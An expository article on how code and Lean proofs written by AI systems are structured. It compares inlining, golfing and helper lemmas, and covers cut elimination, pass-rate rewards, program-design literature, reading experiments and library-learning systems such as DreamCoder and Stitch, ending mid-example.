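# Choosing the level of abstraction in machine-written code and formal proofs

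## Why working code and checked proofs can still be badly built

Large programs and large formal proofs consist of named parts. In a program, these are mostly functions. In a formal proof, which is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step, they are definitions, theorems and lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones). An abstraction is a part that people can use through its stated interface, without reading its contents. Anyone who writes code or proofs must repeatedly decide which pieces of work to make into separate named parts, which to leave in place, and how general to make the named parts.

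AI systems now make many of these decisions. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) measured one AI-generated library of formal mathematics with 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as the main human-reviewed library. Such output can pass every mechanical check and still be poorly built, in two opposite ways. One is too much inlining, which means writing out arguments or computations wherever they are needed instead of naming them as separate parts. This makes the text long and repetitive, and leaves nothing to reuse. The other is golfing, which means making code or a proof as short as possible, whether or not anyone can still read it.

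### What a test suite and a proof checker establish

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares each result with the expected one. If every test passes, the program behaves correctly on those inputs, but it may still fail on others. Its code may also be badly organised, because ordinary tests check only behaviour. This matters more now that nearly every model passes, since the tests no longer separate better code from worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from software projects.

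A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee, since a proof covers every case. Most recent work on the quality of machine-written proofs concerns Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A Lean user states a theorem and writes a proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Most people generate those steps with tactics instead of writing them by hand. Tactics are commands that transform or close the current goal, and some run a search algorithm. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic produces an explicit proof term for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass.

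Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, the word `sorry`. It uses an axiom that can prove anything, and Lean's documentation warns against leaving it in finished work. A file without the placeholder is called "sorry-free", but its theorems may still depend on lemmas elsewhere that contain `sorry`. Lean's editor shows a double check mark beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if it relies on such a lemma. The command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on `sorry`.

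Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has about 2.4 million lines, according to Asher and Pellegrino. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* reports 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom are maintainers who can accept contributions. Mathlib's instructions for contributors require the main version to compile without errors, contain no `sorry` and have the maintainers' approval.

Approval is still necessary after the kernel has checked everything, partly for reasons of correctness. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant to prove. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, draws this distinction explicitly. A definition can likewise differ from what its author intended, and mathlib's maintainers call checking definitions perhaps the most important function of review.

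The maintainers of mathlib have the slogan "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point", because they commit to keeping accepted code working indefinitely. The questions for reviewers in mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide* include whether the names follow the library's conventions, whether a long proof should be split into several lemmas, whether a result is general enough for known future needs, and whether the library already contains it. A proof can satisfy the kernel and still fail on all four counts. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) points out that it may also force later users to work around duplicated definitions or awkward conversions between types.

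### One small proof in three forms

The intersection s ∩ t of two sets contains whatever belongs to both of them. The order makes no difference, so s ∩ t = t ∩ s. To prove this, it is enough to show that every member of the left side belongs to the right side, and the reverse. Here is a Lean proof that writes the argument out once for each direction:

```lean
example {α : Type*} (s t : Set α) : s ∩ t = t ∩ s := by
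  ext x
  constructor
  · intro h
    exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
  · intro h
    exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The tactic `ext x` turns the equation into a claim about an arbitrary object x, and `constructor` splits that claim into its two directions. In each direction, `h` is a pair of facts, that x belongs to one set and that x belongs to the other. The last line returns the two facts in the opposite order.

Both directions use the same argument, so a helper can carry it. A helper is a function or lemma that serves a larger function or proof:

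```lean
theorem mem_inter_swap {α : Type*} {s t : Set α} {x : α}
    (h : x ∈ s ∩ t) : x ∈ t ∩ s :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

example {α : Type*} (s t : Set α) : s ∩ t = t ∩ s := by
  ext x
  exact ⟨mem_inter_swap, mem_inter_swap⟩
```

One helper is enough because it holds for any two sets. For the reverse direction, Lean applies it with s and t swapped. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theorem to show that purely mechanical extraction turns the two fragments into two lemmas that differ only in the order of s and t.

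The proof also shrinks to a line or so, either by calling automation or by writing the term directly:

```lean
example {α : Type*} (s t : Set α) : s ∩ t = t ∩ s := by
  ext; simp [and_comm]

example {α : Type*} (s t : Set α) : s ∩ t = t ∩ s :=
  Set.ext fun _ ↦ ⟨fun ⟨a, b⟩ ↦ ⟨b, a⟩, fun ⟨a, b⟩ ↦ ⟨b, a⟩⟩
```

The tactic `simp` simplifies the goal using a stored database of facts and, here, `and_comm`, the fact that "p and q" means the same as "q and p". The textbook chapter *Sets and Functions* gives both kinds of short proof and offers the dense term to readers who like "inscrutable" ones. The dense term still contains the swap twice, since golfing removed only the words around it.

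The written-out proof is the easiest to follow from top to bottom, and a beginner may well prefer it. But the reader has to compare the two halves to discover that they are identical, which takes a moment here and much longer when each half is forty lines. With the helper, the reader learns one extra name and can then take the swap on trust. With the `simp` call, the reader can see that the step is routine but not why it holds.

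A later editor cares about how many repairs each version would need if a definition changed. If mathlib changed its definition of intersection so that `h` no longer unpacked into a pair, the written-out proof and the dense term would each need two repairs, and the helper version would need one. The `simp` call would probably still work, as long as someone kept its database up to date.

The helper's interface protects its users. An interface is the set of names and statements that let people use a part without unfolding how its author built it. For a lemma, that is everything before the `:=`. A definition also needs lemmas that describe how it behaves, and mathlib's reviewers ask authors to supply them. Asher and Pellegrino give the real numbers as an example. Mathlib constructs them from Cauchy sequences (sequences whose terms draw ever closer together), but outside a few files its proofs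 use only properties such as completeness, so the maintainers could replace the construction without affecting most of the library.

The versions hardly differ for the kernel. It checks the swap once or twice, and `simp` spends a little time searching before there is a term to check. That time becomes significant in long proofs that rely on heavy automation. Mathlib's maintainers think something is usually wrong when a proof has to raise Lean's default resource limits.

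The `simp` call is probably the best version for this theorem, because the step is routine and a named helper would add clutter unless other proofs need it. The review guide accepts golfing where it does not sacrifice readability, and generally accepts it for trivial results. Fu and colleagues' scoring rules similarly allow broad automation on local routine goals and penalise it where it hides the main idea of a proof.

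When the library already has a theorem, using it is better than proving it again. For example, the mathlib documentation's *Sets in Lean, sheet 7*, a course sheet from 2021, lists the commutativity of set intersection as `set.inter_comm`. Human contributors also overlook existing theorems. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a mathlib contribution whose first draft reconstructed a result about closed maps that the library already provided. The accepted revision replaced the argument with a single call.

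### The same choice in Python

The following function reports whether two lists contain the same items, ignoring order and repetition. It too has a part that runs once in each direction.

```python
# written out
def same_items(a, b):
    for x in a:
        if x not in b:
            return False
    for x in b:
        if x not in a:
            return False
    return True

# with a helper
def contains_all(a, b):
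    """Report whether every item of b is in a."""
    for x in b:
        if x not in a:
            return False
    return True

def same_items(a, b):
    return contains_all(a, b) and contains_all(b, a)

# in one line
def same_items(a, b):
    return set(a) == set(b)
```

All three versions give the same answers on lists of numbers or strings, so tests that use only such lists will not reveal any difference between them. If someone then asks for a comparison of names that ignores capitalization, both loops in the written-out version have to change, and an editor who misses one leaves a function that treats its two arguments differently. The version with the helper has only one loop to change, but any other code that calls `contains_all` will then ignore capitalization too, whether or not it should.

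The one-line version is the clearest to anyone who knows Python's sets. It is also much the fastest on long lists, because it does not compare each item with every item in the other list. But it has a hidden condition that the items cannot themselves be lists, because Python cannot put a list inside a set. The function fails with an error on such items, while the longer versions handle them. Whether the interface needs to allow such items depends on who will call the function.

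### Four qualities and several kinds of reader

"Quality" covers several things that these examples pull apart:

- Readability is the ease with which someone can work out from the text what it does, or why its argument holds.
- Maintainability is how cheaply and safely people can change the text later.
- Modularity is the degree to which people can understand and change one part without touching the others.
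- Reusability is the fitness of a part for purposes other than the one that prompted it.

The written-out proof is readable but offers nothing to reuse. Marking `mem_inter_swap` as `private` would leave the file as modular as before, but no other file could use the lemma. Kadam, who uses terms from the software standard ISO/IEC 25010, measures readability and maintainability as one dimension, and a combined score like this can hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other.

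The right level of abstraction depends on who will use the code or proof next. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that two correct proofs establish a statement equally well, yet one may suit a given purpose better. A reviewer wants to see quickly whether the statement is right and whether the library already has it. A later developer wants repairs to be small when a dependency changes, and a student may want the steps that an expert would skip. The next reader may also be an AI agent. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of over 3.2 million lines of Lean in which agents repair the code after each mathlib update and regularly rewrite it to be more concise, compile faster and use less memory. An agent may be able to work with proofs too dense for a student to follow, but it still has to find every copy of a repeated argument.

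### Rewards for passing, and what they may explain

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train models to write code. The model produces attempts, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes unit-test feedback as a standard recipe, with a reward that depends on passing all the tests. For proofs, the reward can depend on whether Lean accepts the proof.

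Under such a reward, every version of `same_items` earns 1, and so does every version of the s ∩ t proof. Training methods that compare several attempts at the same task then have no basis for favoring one version over another. The reward does not count the hour that the helper may save somebody next year.

Finer-grained rewards do not necessarily lead to better-built code or proofs. Li and colleagues also study rewards for the share of tests passed, which still depend only on the code's behaviour. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds a reward for each tactic based on its validity, not on how well it fits into a larger design.

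Fu and colleagues argue that this "compile-first" objective is partly why generated proofs are less modular and reusable than those in mature libraries. This hypothesis is plausible, but a reward that ignores structure does not favour bad structure either. It would explain why training does not correct a model that inlines everything, but not why the model started to. Kadam reports two other training effects that may contribute. Some reward models favour longer answers, and a bias in one popular reinforcement-learning method lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Researchers have not directly studied how either effect influences code quality. Developers also do not have to reward passing alone, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, includes structural quality among the possible targets of a reward. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly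 by training the same model with and without a reward for structure and comparing what it writes.

These faults have been observed, so their existence does not depend on the hypothesis. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 model configurations on 21 small programming tasks, each with ordinary tests and a hidden check on structure. In 64 of the 483 outcomes, the code passed every test but failed the structural check. One task asked for an addition function that works on several types of number, and 17 of the 23 configurations wrote a separate, nearly identical definition for each type when one generic definition would have been enough.

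Asher and Pellegrino counted inline claims in Lean libraries, which are facts established inside one proof that no other proof can use. The four AI-generated libraries in their study have 0.81 to 3.22 inline claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in three human-written ones. In the AI-generated libraries, 14 to 37% of declarations are private, compared with 1 to 4% in the human-written ones.

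The cause is uncertain here too. Mathlib's contributors maintain a separate archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, about as many as the more restrained AI-generated libraries. Proofs written to reach a single result may have that many whoever writes them. Age may also matter, because mathlib has had years of refactoring (restructuring that preserves what it proves). Purpose does not explain the private declarations in the AI-generated libraries, because such declarations make up only 3.3% of the archive. They would be expected from a system that only has to produce code that compiles, but six libraries and mathlib are too few to separate that explanation from others. Asher and Pellegrino do not present their figures as an estimate of what AI authorship causes.

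## What a named function, lemma or definition gains and costs

### Counting tokens

Suppose a program needs the same fragment in n places, and the fragment is L tokens long, where a token is a single word, number or symbol. Writing it out each time costs nL tokens. The alternative is to write it once under a name. That costs L tokens for the fragment, h for a header (the name, the inputs and, for a lemma, the statement) and c for each call, or L + h + nc in all. If L is greater than c, naming makes the text shorter when

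n > (L + h)/(L − c)

If the fragment is no longer than the call that would replace it, naming it never saves anything.

If a header takes 10 tokens and each call takes 6, naming a 40-token fragment saves tokens from the second use, because the break-even point is (10 + 40)/(40 − 6), or about 1.5 uses. Naming an 8-token fragment breaks even at nine uses and saves tokens from the tenth.

| Fragment | Uses | Written out each time | Named once |
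|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 1 | 40 | 56 |
| 40 tokens | 2 | 80 | 62 |
| 40 tokens | 10 | 400 | 110 |
| 8 tokens | 2 | 16 | 30 |
| 8 tokens | 9 | 72 | 72 |
| 8 tokens | 10 | 80 | 78 |

Naming a part that is used only once always adds tokens, in this case 16. The helper `mem_inter_swap` from the proof of s ∩ t = t ∩ s also adds tokens, because its statement is longer than its proof and it is used only twice.

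The count extends from one fragment to a whole library. Its general form is the principle of minimum description length: choose the set of definitions D that minimises

size of D + total size of the programs or proofs written with D

Whether a definition belongs in D depends on what else is in D, because adding one definition may reduce how often another is used. Library-learning systems automatically search for a set of reusable parts that makes some version of this total small.

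Of the two faults of machine-written text, heavy inlining increases the total description length and golfing reduces it. Golfing does so even when it adds no named part and leaves a proof that nobody can follow. A low total is therefore weak evidence of good structure unless something else rules out golfing.

### Nested lemmas and cut elimination

Nesting multiplies the saving. Suppose one lemma uses a step twice, a second lemma uses the first lemma twice, and so on up to a twentieth. The twenty lemmas contain 40 calls in total. Without the names, the twentieth lemma alone would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 copies of the step.

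*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) gives a theorem whose proof is exponentially shorter with lemmas. The theorem is that if an object a has a property P, and a function f preserves P, then P still holds after 2ⁿ applications of f to a. Every proof without lemmas has to invoke 2ⁿ times the assumption that f preserves P. With lemmas, one can prove that two applications preserve P, use that result twice to cover four applications, use the new result twice to cover eight, and so on, finishing in a number of steps proportional to n.

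In proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects, a lemma corresponds to a "cut". The cut rule combines two proofs. If the assumptions Γ prove A, and the assumptions Δ together with A prove C, then Γ and Δ together prove C:

Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C give Γ, Δ ⊢ C

A cut joins a proof of the lemma A to a proof that uses A, and A does not appear in the result. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in standard systems of logic, a mechanical procedure can turn any proof with cuts into a proof of the same result without them. The procedure moves each cut up through the proof until it reaches the steps that establish A and break it into its parts. If A has the form "B implies D", the procedure then replaces the cut on A with cuts on B and D, which are shorter formulas. It repeats this until no cuts remain.

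In Lean, the tactic `have` makes a cut inside a single proof. It produces the inline claims that Asher and Pellegrino counted. Here the claim `h3` has two uses:

```lean
example (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a ≤ c ∧ a ≠ c := by
  have h3 : a < c := Nat.lt_trans h1 h2
  exact ⟨Nat.le_of_lt h3, Nat.ne_of_lt h3⟩

-- the same proof with the cut eliminated
example (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a ≤ c ∧ a ≠ c :=
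  ⟨Nat.le_of_lt (Nat.lt_trans h1 h2), Nat.ne_of_lt (Nat.lt_trans h1 h2)⟩
```

Eliminating the cut replaces each use of `h3` with its proof. If a claim is used once, its proof moves to that place, and if it is never used, its proof disappears. The proof is duplicated only if the claim is used several times.

The copies can make a proof much longer. Carbone and Semmes (1997) report in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* that eliminating cuts causes an exponential expansion for some theorems of propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and" and "implies". The expansion can be far larger in predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed around 1980 that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power n, bounds the size of the cut-free proof. Buss (2012) proved in *Sharpened Lower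 Bounds for Cut Elimination* that the height of the tower can come within a constant of the depth of the formulas in the original proof.

Such growth is possible because removing one cut can create another. When a lemma is an implication, replacing its name with its proof may put that proof next to the proof of the lemma's hypothesis, which makes a new cut. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, ranks cuts by how deeply implications nest on the left side of their formulas. Removing cuts of rank zero causes at most single-exponential growth, and only cuts of higher rank can create new cuts when removed.

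In *Don't eliminate cut*, the philosopher George Boolos (1984) gave a valid inference whose derivation takes a few pages with lemmas. According to Aryal's summary, the derivation without lemmas would be too long to write down in the physical universe. *Explosion and Cut Required* reproduces a passage in which Boolos values natural deduction, the system with lemmas, less for its resemblance to ordinary reasoning than for allowing "subsidiary conclusions". Gentzen's theorem shows that lemmas add nothing to what these systems can prove, but without them a proof can be too long for anyone to write.

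### Mathlib with everything written out

These results concern worst cases, and real mathematics might have expanded much less. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathlib. The paper took a version from October 2025 with about 464,000 elements (definitions, lemmas, theorems and the like) and recorded which elements each one refers to, and how often. From this it computed each element's "unwrapped length", the number of basic symbols that remain after replacing every reference with its contents, down to Lean's core. This didn't require writing out the expansion, because an element's unwrapped length is the sum of the unwrapped lengths of everything it refers to, counting repeats.

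Unwrapped length roughly doubles with each extra layer of dependency, and the deepest elements are about 300 layers deep. The longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. The text that people wrote hardly grows with depth, and its median length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost every layer. One statement about vector bundles takes 7 tokens and unwraps to 10⁴⁸.

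Mathlib as a whole is thus like the case Boolos described, in that nobody could write it without named parts. But the figure is not evidence that mathlib's contributors chose good parts, because a library with 300 layers of badly chosen parts, each layer using the one below a couple of times, would expand at the same rate. The expansion unfolds definitions and statements as well as lemmas, so 10¹⁰⁴ is the result of removing every kind of name.

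Within single proofs, the savings are usually tiny. Aryal measured the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks in about 143,000 mathlib proofs and about 26,000 proofs from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Even ideal sharing of repeated steps could halve the size of only 2.1% of mathlib's proofs. But a few mathlib proofs contain hundreds of nested cuts and would grow by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ without them.

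Aryal applied the break-even rule to individual cuts, counting the header and each call as one step. A cut with u uses and a proof of size p saves space when (u − 1)p > u + 1, so a cut used twice saves space if its proof has at least four steps. By this rule, 13% of mathlib's proofs are larger with their cuts than without them, compared with 40% of OpenAI's. The average effect per proof is small in both libraries, with cuts making mathlib's proofs about 1% smaller and OpenAI's about 2.5% larger.

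The AI-written proofs also repeat pieces of proof that were worth naming. Aryal removed all the cuts, looked for identical pieces of proof, and calculated what share of the available saving the original cuts could achieve. The share was 73% in mathlib, 61% in two human research projects and 31% in OpenAI's library. Part of that gap comes from automation, because tactics such as `omega`, which settles arithmetic goals, generate long, repetitive certificates that authors cannot tidy. For proofs that use no automation, the shares are 86%, 82% and 55%.

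Aryal found no clear difference between mathlib and OpenAI's library in how much space separate lemmas save. Pasting every local lemma into the places that use it would multiply the size of the median project by about 2.1 in mathlib and 2.8 in OpenAI's library, and chance could explain the gap. The method also recognises only identical pieces. A lemma that holds for every x saves nothing by this measure if it is used once at x = 3 and once at x = 5, although most useful lemmas are applied to different values in this way.

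The right amount of sharing also depends on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a self-contained structure of reusable lemmas is harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra. Asher and Pellegrino find that proofs longer than 200 tokens make up 26% of mathlib's proof text, ranging from 0 to 53% by area. If an AI-written analysis library looks poorly divided into lemmas compared with mathlib's average, the subject may be part of the reason.

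Aryal reports that 74% of the cuts in mathlib have exactly one use. The inequality therefore rejects about three-quarters of the intermediate claims in a library that people have reviewed line by line, which is a problem for the whole approach. It is much more likely that these claims serve a purpose other than saving space than that the reviewers were careless. A claim with one use can help the reader see how far the argument has got.

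### Hidden decisions and deep interfaces

In software, a part with only one use can still be worth naming, because this can confine a later change to one place. Parnas (1971), in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. One design had a module for each stage, such as reading the input, rearranging the words and sorting. These modules all relied on how the program stored the lines in memory, so changing the storage format meant editing nearly all of them. In the other design, only one module relied on the storage format, and the rest got words and characters by calling a few of its functions. Changing the format then meant editing only that module.

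Parnas advised listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and giving each one a module that hides it from the others, an approach called information hiding. This criterion does not depend on n or L. A function with a single caller can be worth having if it is the only place that knows a file format, and ten identical lines in ten places may be harmless if they will never change. Mathlib's real numbers are an example of information hiding in a library of proofs.

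In *A Philosophy of Software Design*, the computer scientist John Ousterhout compares the interface that a module's users must learn with the functionality behind it. A "deep" module has a small interface over a lot of functionality. A "shallow" one has an interface nearly as complicated as its content, like the 8-token fragment above with its 10-token header. Token counts understate the difference, because a header takes a moment to write but every later reader has to learn it.

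Ousterhout argues mainly against the advice in Robert Martin's *Clean Code* that functions should be very small. In *APOSD vs. Clean Code*, Ousterhout (2025) announced the record of a discussion he and Martin had held over several months. *'A Philosophy of Software Design' by John Ousterhout* (2025), a review of the book, summarizes the objection to very short functions as being that they create many interfaces to learn and offer little value in return. The reviewer thinks this goes too far, partly because splitting a long function gives each piece a clear name. *Deep vs shallow modules* (2023) similarly defends small functions, arguing that someone who trusts a good name does not have to look inside the function, just as programmers rarely read the source of the standard library.

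The two sides disagree on an empirical question, whether readers stop at a function's name or open the function to check it. A shallow function adds little work for readers who stop at the name, but those who open it read the same code plus an extra header and lose their place. Martin does not claim to have settled the question. Martin writes that the rule that functions should be small "is not an assertion that I can justify" and offers four decades of experience as support.

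### The wrong shared part

The token count applies only if the n identical fragments stay identical. In *The Wrong Abstraction*, the programmer and author Sandi Metz describes what happens when they do not. A programmer notices duplication and extracts it into a shared part. Then a new requirement arrives that the part almost meets. The next programmer feels obliged to keep the part, so they add a parameter and a conditional. More requirements bring more of both.

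The helper `contains_all`, from the function that compares two lists, could go the same way. One caller wants to ignore capitalisation and another wants to skip blank entries:

```python
def contains_all(a, b, ignore_case=False, skip_blanks=False):
    """Report whether every item of b is in a."""
    if ignore_case:
        a = [x.lower() for x in a]
        b = [x.lower() for x in b]
    for x in b:
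        if skip_blanks and x == "":
            continue
        if x not in a:
            return False
    return True
```

A shared function with two on/off parameters has four possible behaviours, and one with five has thirty-two. Each caller needs only one of these behaviours, but anyone who edits the function has to consider them all. The function's original description is also false whenever one of the parameters is on. The shared version may still use the fewest tokens.

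The slogan "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction" came out of Metz's remedy, which is to paste the shared code back into every caller, delete whatever that caller does not need, and then look again for duplication. Metz often found that the callers had been running quite different code.

Programmers draw different lessons from the slogan. *Repeat Yourself* concludes that it is better to wait until the last moment before settling on a shared part, because once other people's code depends on it, changing it may break their code. Drapper objects that Metz never argued against extracting. Drapper thinks a part that fits today's needs is as right as it can be today, and the mistake is to keep it after the needs change. Metz's account supports this view, since the programmer who makes the first extraction in it does nothing wrong. But Drapper's advice depends on someone being willing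 and able to undo the extraction, which is realistic inside one team's code and much less so in a published library.

The break-even formula depends on n, which an author writing the first use does not yet know. For the 40-token fragment, naming it at once loses 16 tokens if no second use comes and saves 18 if exactly one does. If those are the only two outcomes, naming early saves tokens on average when the chance of a second use is above about 47%. An author who can extract the part later has little reason to name it early, provided that whoever writes the second use finds the first; otherwise, waiting leads to duplicates. Library authors have more reason to name early, since their future users cannot easily restructure the library.

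### What happens when people read the code

Whether extraction helps a reader depends heavily on what the author extracts. da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, gave eight short programs to 32 beginners and tracked their eyes while they worked out what each program would print. Each program existed in two versions, one with a piece of logic written in place and one with it extracted into a method (Java's term for a function) with a descriptive name. Each participant saw four programs of each kind and never saw both versions of one program, so sixteen people read each version. These are the median times spent on the whole program, with p-values corrected for the number of tests:

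| Task | Inlined | Extracted | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next prime | 132.6 s | 61.6 s | 0.10 |
| Highest grade | 92.6 s | 32.3 s | 0.14 |
| Factorial | 81.3 s | 22.1 s | 0.02 |
| Number of digits | 66.4 s | 38.2 s | 0.17 |
| Multiples of three | 39.2 s | 49.0 s | 0.22 |
| Check if even | 28.3 s | 36.3 s | 0.06 |
| Sum of numbers | 15.9 s | 30.9 s | 0.02 |
| Area of a square | 7.7 s | 14.9 s | 0.02 |

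On the affected lines, extraction cut the time for the factorial program by 78.8% but raised it by 166.9% for the program that computes the area of a square. Across all eight programs, the difference in time was not significant.

The four programs that took readers more than a minute when inlined were all quicker with a method, and the four that took less were all slower. We would expect this from the idea of deep and shallow parts. A reader who looks up a method that multiplies a side by itself finds only a single multiplication, whereas `calculateFactorial` saves them from tracing a loop. But the pattern is probably weaker than it looks. Only three of the eight differences are significant, and sorting the tasks by their inlined times exaggerates the effect, because if a group happened to be slow on the inlined version, the task ranks higher and extraction also looks better.

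The factorial result may also depend on the kind of task. A participant who sees the name and knows what a factorial is can work out the answer without reading the loop. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns against tasks that let people avoid most of the work. Skipping the loop is the benefit that a named part is supposed to bring, but the experiment shows this benefit only for accurate names, not for a method called `calculateFactorial` that has a bug in it.

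Programmers' preferences are a poor guide to these gains and costs. Da Costa and colleagues also surveyed 58 other beginners, many of whom preferred the extracted versions as more readable and reusable, even for some tasks on which extraction had slowed the experiment's participants. *"To Clean-Code or Not To Clean-Code" A Survey among Practitioners* (2022) found that 39 professional developers largely believed Martin's principles make code easier to read and faster to change, but noted that existing evidence both confirms and contradicts those principles.

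Experienced developers do not agree on where to divide code either. In *How Developers Extract Functions*, Braver and Feitelson (2022) merged the functions of a module from Requests, a widely used Python library, into one long function and asked developers to split it up again. The 23 who returned results extracted between 3 and 10 functions, which held between 37 and 95% of the code, compared with 51% in the original module. Three-quarters of the new functions began at or next to an `if` or a `try`, which anyone can spot from the indentation without understanding the logic. The developers ranked cohesive logic as their most important criterion and function length as their least, yet more than half of their functions were 10 to 14 lines long.

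Braver and Feitelson knew of no earlier controlled experiment on how people define functions, and they did not test whether any of the 23 versions was easier to work with. But the versions varied so much that a measure scoring machine-written code by its resemblance to one human version would give most of these developers' versions a lower score too.

The evidence against terse code is firmer, but it comes from very small examples. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, studied 14 small patterns that may mislead readers. Several pack two actions into one expression. For example, `V1 = V2++` copies a value and then adds one to the original, while a plainer version uses two statements. They showed 132 computer science students short programs with and without the patterns and asked what each would print. For 7 of the 14 patterns, mistakes were between 2.7 and 56 times more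 likely when the pattern was present. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites similar results for Python, as well as analyses of real Java projects that link the patterns to code with more bugs.

Some patterns on the list, such as misleading indentation or a variable with two purposes, aren't terse, so the finding is about code that misleads, whether through brevity or something else. The students were also beginners, who are more likely to be confused than helped by an unfamiliar operator. None of these experiments tested formal proofs. A dense Lean term could be easier to work with than dense Java, because the kernel catches any mistake in it, or harder, because the reader can't see the intermediate goals without opening an editor.

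### Questions to ask of a proposed part

No formula covers all these considerations, but some of them lead to questions that a reviewer can check.

One way to test whether someone can state a part without mentioning its first use is to move it to an empty file and describe it from its header alone. The original `contains_all` passes because its description, "every item of b is in a", doesn't mention comparing lists for equality. The version with switches fails because explaining the switches requires talking about the callers. A lemma whose hypotheses reproduce most of the context of one long proof also fails. Moving it out shortens that proof but doesn't create anything that another proof could use.

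A reviewer can test a name by hiding the body, showing a reader the name and header, and asking what the part will return or prove. The name `contains_all` does reasonably well, but it leaves open which list has to contain the other, and a caller who guesses wrong will get no error message.

To test whether callers can ignore the body of a function, lemma or definition, one can replace that body with another that fits the same description and see what breaks. In Lean this matters mainly for definitions, because no proof can depend on how a lemma was proved. Proofs do unfold definitions, and marking a definition `irreducible`, which blocks most unfolding, exposes the proofs that rely on how it was constructed. In Python, replacing the loop in `contains_all` with a comparison of sets would break any caller whose items are lists, which a set cannot hold.

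A named part that is too specific makes later users write near-copies or convert their data to fit, while one that is too general makes every caller supply arguments or prove conditions that do not matter to them. The next few known uses are a better guide to the right level of generality than imagined ones. The lemma `mem_inter_swap` works for any two sets, but Lean already has the more general `And.symm`, which swaps any pair of facts and would do the same job in that proof. Using `And.symm` directly relies on mathlib defining membership in an intersection as such a pair, a detail the more specific lemma hides.

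## Programs that learn reusable parts by compressing examples

Library-learning systems choose named parts automatically, so they can be used to test the description-length principle. If the principle is a good guide to structure, the parts these systems find should help solve new problems and make sense to people.

### The learning loop

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, gave a system of that name some basic operations and a set of small tasks, most of them specified by examples of inputs and outputs. DreamCoder then repeats a cycle:

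1. It tries to solve the tasks, testing candidate programs in an order that a neural network suggests. It keeps up to five solutions for each task and prefers short ones.
2. It rewrites the solutions in many equivalent forms and looks for structure they share, because two programs can use the same idea without having any text in common.
3. It adds the part that most reduces the description length of the library and the rewritten solutions together, and goes on adding parts until none reduces it further.
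4. It trains the network on solved tasks and on tasks it makes up from the library, then returns to the first step with the larger library.

Adding a part to the library can speed up or slow down the next search. The number of candidate programs grows roughly as b^d, where d is the length of the program and b is the number of functions worth trying at each point. A new part lowers d for the tasks that can use it but raises b for every task, so a part that few tasks need slows the search.

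One experiment used 218 list-processing problems, half of them for training. DreamCoder built about 20 functions, each from earlier ones. It first learned `filter`, which keeps the elements of a list that meet a condition. It then used `filter` to define a function that finds the largest element of a list, then one that finds the nth largest, and finally a program that sorts a list by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls, compared with 32 when written in the starting operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10⁷² years.

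On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. The trained network accounts for part of the improvement, but versions without library learning did worse, as did a version that stored whole solutions in the library instead of compressing them. This last comparison is the best evidence for compression here, because both versions could reuse earlier work, but only the full system had to find what the solutions shared.

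The rewriting step takes a lot of computation. Two short list programs, one doubling each element and the other subtracting one from each, have about 10¹⁴ equivalent forms within the limits Ellis and colleagues set. DreamCoder found among them the function `map`, which applies an operation to every element of a list. A typical training run took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

### Stitch and a part without a meaning

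*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, a tool that speeds up the compression step. Stitch matches patterns in the programs as written, without rewriting them first. It starts from an empty pattern and fills in one blank at a time. Filling a blank never increases the number of places where the pattern fits, and a reusable part can't save more text than it replaces. Stitch can therefore calculate a limit on how much any completion of a pattern could save, and it drops the pattern if a part it has already found saves more. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and compressed the programs about as well or better.

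Bowers and colleagues explain the method with three tiny programs, which look like this in Python:

```python
# before
lambda x: 3 + (2 + 4) * 2
lambda xs: [3 + 4 * (3 + x) for x in xs]
lambda x: 2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))

# after
def fn0(a, b):
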